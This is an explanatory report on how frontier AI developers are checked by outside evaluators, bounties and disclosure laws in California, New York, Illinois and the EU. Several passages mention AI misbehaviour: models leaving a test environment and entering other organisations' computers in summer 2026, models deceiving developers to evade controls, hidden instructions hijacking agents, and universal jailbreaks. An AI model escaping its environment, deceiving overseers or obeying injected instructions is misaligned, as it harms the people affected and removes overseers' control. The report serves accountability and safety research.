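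| OpenAI and METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | The first phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six researchers spend four months looking for signs that models undermine human control | OpenAI must confirm what employees tell them before they publish it, unless they can establish it independently |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
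| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers study models' internals during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team company laptops and office space, and encouraged its own staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

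OpenAI's terms are narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to more people, and that there are no standards yet for such work.

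By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had negotiated the right to describe such limits publicly, so readers of its eventual report will know that a clean result covers little. A confidential contract might have hidden this.

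### Pay, publication and friends

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that the amount never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to please the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs.

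METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing from them. It is funded by donations and no longer accepts any from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier post, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to such donations within limits and listed them among its conflicting incentives.

Donors can also have conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators belong to one network of funders and staff with close ties to the AI industry. The network grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on a donor who owns shares in that developer and could lose money if the evaluator's report is unfavorable.

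Personal ties are harder to measure. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face intrusion is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that it is not, and points out that the rules for accountants would generally treat an auditor as having a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

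These ties don't show that any finding was wrong, and METR did publicly disagree with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. But readers cannot see the disagreements that an evaluator dropped. Embedding evaluators in a developer's office may make this worse. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but each rotation would replace someone who had just learned where to look.

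Evaluators' right to publish has improved since 2025. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released that year required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything, and classed the contract's own terms as confidential. Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators control their own reports, subject to redaction, and can tell readers when a redaction matters.

Redaction can still remove most of what a sceptic would want to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern for a report about the pace of its research. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but have to trust that the evidence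 supports it.

### Not enough people

Developers compete for the people who could check them. In August 2026 METR had 35 staff and offered salaries of up to $503,000, yet Barnes said it lacked people more than money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff an ambitious system of outside checks, such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training more may take longer than many expect.

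Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. In January 2026, Miles Brundage launched AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing but does not sell it. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that teams could cover the necessary skills by combining people from audit firms, security companies, safety non-profits and universities. This would be cheaper and make better use of scarce specialists, but a team with only one specialist in frontier models would struggle to notice that specialist's mistakes.

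Because of the shortage, developers can also weaken a checker unintentionally by hiring its best people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying one checker, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to please the developer beyond its next fee.

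### An industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing a body of their own. It would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea comes from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, a private body that writes rules for them, inspects them and can expel them.

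Such a body could pay evaluators from a common fund and assign them to companies, as in Gujarat, so that no developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. It might also be able to afford tests too expensive for a small non-profit. But its members would share an interest in tests that all of them pass, and large companies could write rules that mainly burden smaller competitors. FINRA gets its power from law, which requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. A developer could leave a voluntary body if it disliked the findings.

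### Remedies and their costs

Most of the proposed remedies borrow from financial auditing, most obviously accreditation. The White House accord that developers signed in September requires independent auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence means. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and outside reviews of assessors' work. The gap in the accord is real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules.

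A stronger objection is that nobody knows what an accredited auditor should do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies do not usually make structured claims that anyone could clearly refute. Accreditation could therefore certify that an auditor followed a procedure before anyone had shown that the procedure works. For now, accreditation seems more useful in fields with established methods, such as information security.

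Pooled funding deals more directly with the conflict of interest created by fees. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year would raise $10 million, enough to pay about 20 people at METR's top salary. Whoever controls the pool could still favour lenient evaluators, so it matters who appoints the fund's managers. A government fund would be exposed to political pressure, while an industry fund would be exposed to the shared interests of its members.

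Publishing contracts costs almost nothing. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, evaluators disclose the conditions of their work, and Transluce has promised to list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. However, disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest and may make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice, and the people they advised did not discount that advice enough.

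AEF-1 also sets limits on conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds gaps in them. AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The limits also don't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access as leverage.

A cooling-off period would address the conflicts of interest that arise when evaluators move between jobs at the companies they examine. OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes provisions for one. Former employees often know best where to look for problems, so a two-year ban on examining a former employer would exclude some of the best candidates from a very small pool. A ban on joining a company soon after examining it would do less damage, because the evaluator could use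 her knowledge first, but it might also deter applicants who want to be able to work there later.

### Testing without permission

Independent researchers avoid most of these conflicts, but they risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. In January 2024 the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney reproduced scenes from well-known films. Midjourney had banned Southen's account after he posted his first results. Testers may also have to try to get around safeguards, which terms of service often forbid.

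American law gives such testers partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. This doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice counts as security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2024) therefore asks developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Because attackers can also claim to be doing research, the proposal protects only people who follow rules on disclosure and privacy, and suggests that independent reviewers, such as universities, could vet them.

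OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws, and pays for useful reports through a bug bounty. Traditional bounties cover faults such as stolen passwords or exposed data. SecurityBrief US, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI has added a separate public programme for safety and abuse risks, including hidden instructions that take control of an AI agent. That gives someone who finds the flaw in the email assistant a place and a reason to report it.

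There is some evidence that bounties work. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a guarded model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants found one in more than 3,000 hours. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version of the safeguard to the public. Four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The results show that a safeguard can fail after an earlier version has withstood thousands of hours of skilled attack. They do not show that a larger crowd was better, because the revised safeguard refused fewer harmless requests and may have been easier to break.

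The developer still decides which flaws earn a bounty and what the finder may say about them. Developers don't pay bounties for pointing out that a system card leaves out an important test. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, participants had to sign an agreement that kept their prompts and findings confidential, so a winner could not tell the public how they broke the safeguards.

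## What have governments asked developers to disclose and have checked?

Most ways of checking AI developers depend on the developers' consent, so a developer can close a bounty programme, let an evaluator's contract lapse or soften its safety framework at any time. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required by law some disclosures that were previously voluntary. The three states follow a design called "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues set it out in June 2025 for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill nine months earlier.

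### Trust but verify

Under this design, developers write their own safety rules and publish the evidence behind them, since they know more about their models than any public body does. Outsiders then check what the developers have published. Bommasani and colleagues argued for checking by pointing to industries that hid what they knew. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The public could still learn about warming from academic scientists, who reached similar projections on their own, but it has no second source for much of what AI developers know, such as how a model behaved during training.

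*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, examines how California is putting the idea into practice. According to the study, a government that regulates AI too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. California's law, SB 53, is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence to inform later laws.

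The study describes the approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 gives them few tools to do so. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the statute doesn't let officials demand a developer's test logs or test models themselves. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger evaluation system. A year after the law passed, the state still had to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports it receives.

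### The four sets of rules

The state laws share most of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeat whole paragraphs of it. In Europe, the AI Act sets binding duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

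| Law | Who is covered | What must be published | What goes only to officials | Incident deadlines | Outside audit | Penalties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
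| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | As in California | As in New York | Yearly | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
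| EU, AI Act and Code | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Summaries of the framework and model report, in some cases | Full framework, full model report and incident reports | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for other harms | The Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions; officials may also test the model | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

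The American laws deal only with catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The laws therefore do not restrict what a developer says about bias, fraud or addiction, although other laws may.

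California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion takes in about every 53 minutes. The European maximum would cost the same developer about eleven days' revenue, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In America, the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

### When a promise becomes a duty

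Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked criticism. SB 53 now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and makes failure to follow it a violation. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models used inside the company, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a violation by promising little or by using vague wording, which SaferAI's graders found in most frameworks.

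The rule on changes partly makes up for this. A developer may still weaken a promise in its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, and a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The rule covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents. For example, a developer would break the law by announcing that its model gives novices no useful help with biological weapons when its own trial found that it does, even if its framework never mentioned the trial. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never ran the trial might claim that exemption, so the rule could slightly reward developers for not testing. However, a court could find that confident claims without tests are not reasonable.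 The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework cannot rely on it.

New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects, and its regulator can add reporting duties. Illinois requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form, which would let researchers compare many models without copying figures from long system cards.

In Europe, by contrast, a signatory of the Code must describe and justify its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. Critics of the spring 2025 system cards asked for much the same thing when they wanted to know what result would have changed the company's mind. The signatory must give this account to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, but does not have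 to make it public. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office must also receive a report on each model before it goes on the market.

A developer that declines to sign the EU's code of practice still has to meet the AI Act's duties in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office can first demand documents from any provider, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and it can fine those that withhold information or give misleading answers. It can then ask for access to the model, require changes and, finally, have the model withdrawn. No American state has given its officials comparable powers in these laws.

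### What developers may leave out

All three state laws let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions. A reader of a system card would therefore learn, for example, that details of a private biology test are missing, but not whether a rival could profit from them.

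Illinois gives one outsider, the auditor, access to unredacted versions of everything the law makes a developer publish. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed the rule on redaction, so it could report a redaction that protects nothing. But the developer may also redact the auditor's report before publishing it, and it sends the state the redacted copy. Even when officials ask to see the report, the statute grants them access "with redactions". The auditor, a private firm chosen by the developer, would then know more than the government on whose behalf it is checking.

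In Europe, officials see much more and the public sees less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code requires developers to publish summaries only where they are needed to reduce risk, and it exempts models that count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with others. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. European readers therefore have to trust the regulator, much as readers of a METR review have to trust METR.

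The regulator also needs staff who understand the information it receives. When they finished their work in 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

### The audit in Illinois

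From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and publication, describe any material departures, assess the company's internal controls and sign the report. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

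This is an audit of compliance, so an auditor could find that a developer followed a weak framework perfectly, and someone who read only the summary might think the developer's models are safe. The audit covers section 10 of the act, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. An auditor would check whether the developer follows its own framework's procedures for handling incidents, but the act doesn't require her to look for incidents that the developer should have reported to the state and did not.

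The developer may forbid a reviewer to take notes or copy documents, and may require her to read them on its premises. These restrictions are sensible for protecting model weights, but they would make it much harder for her to defend an unwelcome conclusion a year later.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that Illinois's law relies on a profession that does not exist. Other states have started to build one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene groups to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered firms from selling AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

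### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law relies on publication rather than a minimum ratio. A low published ratio might deter applicants, attract journalists or help someone bring a discrimination claim.

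For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law.

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can decide that its tool falls outside this definition, and it doesn't have to publish that decision or explain it to anyone. So when an employer's website has no audit, an applicant cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses it in an exempt way, or is violating the law.

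For the same reason, the compliance rate cannot be known. It would be 90% if the law applied to only 20 of the 391 employers, but 9% if it applied to 200. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because a missing audit does not show whether an employer obeyed or broke the law. An employer with a bad result can also leave the audit unpublished and, if anyone asks, say that the law never applied.

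The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one that did not comply, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right department.

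The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers followed the law. To complain, an applicant has to know that software scored her, that the law required an audit and that the employer owed her a notice. An employer that ignores the law withholds this information.

### Who decides that a frontier law applies?

The frontier laws leave similar decisions to developers. The state laws cover a model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, and many developers do not publish that figure. Suppose outside researchers estimate that a model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, but could be wrong by a factor of two. The true number could then be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶, so if the developer published no framework, the researchers could not tell whether it had broken the law.

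This matters less for the best-known companies, which publicly accept that the laws cover them, but it could matter for a firm that trains its first large model. New York and Illinois reduce the problem by requiring every large developer to file a statement with the state and publishing the names of those that have filed. A company missing from the list has in effect claimed that it isn't covered, and others can dispute that claim. However, the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. California has no such list, but its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

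Developers also decide what counts as an incident. A "critical safety incident" under the state laws must involve one of these:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm on the catastrophic scale described above
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

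The security-test incidents of summer 2026 seem to fit none of them. The models entered other organisations' computers, but nobody is known to have been injured, and the losses were far below $1 billion. OpenAI's models arguably got around their developer's controls when they left their test environment, but it would also have to be shown that they used deception and increased catastrophic risk. Google's seven weeks of silence were therefore probably lawful in California, where SB 53 had been in force since January.

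The deadlines would have made a difference if the definition had covered such events. Anthropic knew of three incidents by Friday 24 July and published them on 30 July. That would have easily met California's 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois would have required a report to the state within 72 hours, by Monday 27 July. The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline, fits these events much better. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) notes that Europe also has a standard form, which should make reports from different companies easier to compare. Those reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot see whether anyone has filed one about the summer's events.

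### The first year of enforcement

Developers have responded to the duty to publish. Anthropic released a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and other large developers released theirs around the same time. The law may partly explain the new or fuller frameworks that the Future of Life Institute counted in 2026, although some companies weakened their promises in those frameworks.

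Nobody outside government can yet tell how incident reporting is going. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish a combined, anonymised summary each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. A summary with no incidents might mean that nothing serious happened, or that developers read the definition of an incident narrowly. Members of the public may also submit reports, which could reveal some disagreements about what counts as an incident.

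In the best-known accusation so far, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against deception, sabotage or other misbehaviour by such a model, and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it did not believe this model could. It was confident that it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

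The complaint shows what mandatory frameworks add and where they fall short. The Midas Project needed no access to OpenAI, because it could compare a published rule with a published system card, and SB 53 made a discrepancy between them a possible offence. But any developer whose rules can be read in two ways could use OpenAI's defence. If a court accepted that defence, companies would have a reason to write ambiguous rules, whereas a rejection would give them a reason to be precise or to promise less. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so a watchdog cannot take it to court itself if the Attorney General does not act.

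The European Commission prefers to talk to developers in private, and describes "technical compliance dialogues" with them as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and that "in one important way, nothing changes" now that it can impose fines. A regulator may well learn more from engineers talking freely than from lawyers answering formal demands. But a dialogue leaves no public record of what the regulator found wrong or whether the developer fixed it.

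### Employees who report risks

When a developer wrongly decides that a law doesn't apply, or that an event was not an incident, its employees are often the only people who know. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using contracts to prevent them from reporting it. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

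A whistleblower who sues must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps her considerably, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director whom a report accuses.

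These protections cover only employees, such as safety researchers, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears that the company hid a test result probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of law, but not those who report dangers that are legal. Contractors are also weakly protected, and the faulty test environment in the summer's incidents belonged to a contractor. The new protections include no provision for disclosures to journalists.

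Illinois uses the same narrow definition but leaves out California's rule on the burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, the drafters of the safety chapter pointed to limits in the existing legal protections and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, which it did in November 2025. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect workers throughout the industry, including contractors.

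### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

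All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start a month before the standards are due, so they may have little to audit against at first. A company could keep every promise on time without publishing anything that an outsider could check.

The accord may still have some legal effect. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor to examine catastrophic risks, it would probably breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages such risks. Federal consumer law also forbids deceptive claims. Neither law would force the company to hire an auditor.

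### Proposals before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the US federal government the power to test AI models through a programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing a model, and to hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. Those who released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

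This would add the checking that SB 53 leaves out, backed by a penalty that grows. It would also give one government department access to several companies' most valuable secrets, making it an attractive target for spies. A department short of specialists could also delay harmless models while it learned how to test them.

A second approach would make something like SB 53 the national rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". It notes that several companies reported greater biological risks from their models that year and found people using them for cyberattacks. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but evidence from Local Law 144 supports its point that requiring publication achieves little if nobody checks.

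Opponents of state regulation object that developers should not have to follow different rules in each state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The objection is weaker for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and regards them as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere.

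The largest difference between the state laws is that Illinois requires an audit. If Congress adopted California's rules and barred states from exceeding them, it would abolish that requirement before anyone had carried out the first audit.

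## Do developers act on what outside checks find?

An outside evaluator who finds a danger in a model usually can't make the developer do anything about it. The developer can fix the fault, dispute the finding or say nothing. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but not to respond to evaluators.

The fullest evidence on what developers do comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then picked out the findings that seemed to call for a response.

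| Group | Number | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | A distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | A test result about an identifiable model or developer that may show a credible hazard, judged by developers' own public safety frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | An adverse finding that met criteria set in advance |
| No adequate public response | 154 | A significant risk for which the company had not documented a specific and proportionate response |

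The last group is 86.0% of the significant risks, so companies documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179.

A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and link it explicitly to the finding. If an institute reported that a certain kind of prompt gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count. A new filter would count only if the company announced it and credited the institute.

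Because the study used the developers' own frameworks to decide what is hazardous, a company cannot easily object that the researchers applied someone else's standard. But those frameworks mostly concern severe risks, so the study provides little evidence about how companies respond to findings of bias or other everyday harms.

Policymakers responded to few of the findings either. The study documents some policy use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

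### Fixes that nobody announced

The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify. It cannot show that companies ignored 86% of the significant risks, because a company may have fixed a fault without saying so.

Any estimate of the true rate depends on how often companies announce their fixes. If they announce and credit half of them, the 25 documented responses imply about 50 fixes, or 28% of the significant risks. A true rate of 80% would mean that companies fixed 143 and announced only about one in six. That is possible, because a company might have found the same fault itself and seen no reason to credit anyone else, or it might have replaced the model before anyone asked about it.

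Announcing a fix would have revealed little, because the evaluators had already published these findings. Embarrassment is thus a weaker explanation for silence than it would be if only the company knew about the fault. A company worried about attackers could have said it had fixed the fault without explaining how. Silence about a published fault is therefore a somewhat worse sign than silence about a subject nobody has raised, though it is far from proof that the company did nothing.

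Some findings may also have needed no fix. OpenAI points out that a model's performance depends on the "harness", the tools and software around it, and an evaluator's harness may differ from the one customers use. A company could reasonably reject a finding for this reason. But if it never says so, outsiders cannot tell whether it considered the finding and rejected it or just ignored it.

The public record can also overstate how much a company has done in response to outside checks. The company might credit an evaluator with a change it had already planned, or announce a safeguard that doesn't work. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, warns that a company that acknowledges a risk may not have done anything effective about it. The researchers contacted the 178 companies for which they had contact details, so that each could correct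 the record. Their sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, but the same method would work for the 154 findings without a documented response. Someone could ask each developer whether and when it fixed the fault, then ask the original evaluator to repeat the test.

Developers can respond quickly when they choose to. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack that combined the flaws worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The outside finding clearly prompted the fix. But security flaws are unusually easy to fix, because an engineer can often do it without retraining the model. A tendency to deceive users may take months to change, and it is harder to tell when that work is done.

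### What happened to face analysis

Researchers had asked the same question about an older kind of AI. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and reported the error rates by sex and skin type. The programs rarely made mistakes about lighter-skinned men, but got up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong.

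All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
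|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

In 2018, every named company did better than the two that were not named. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) concludes that outside scrutiny exposed hidden bias and led to fairer systems.

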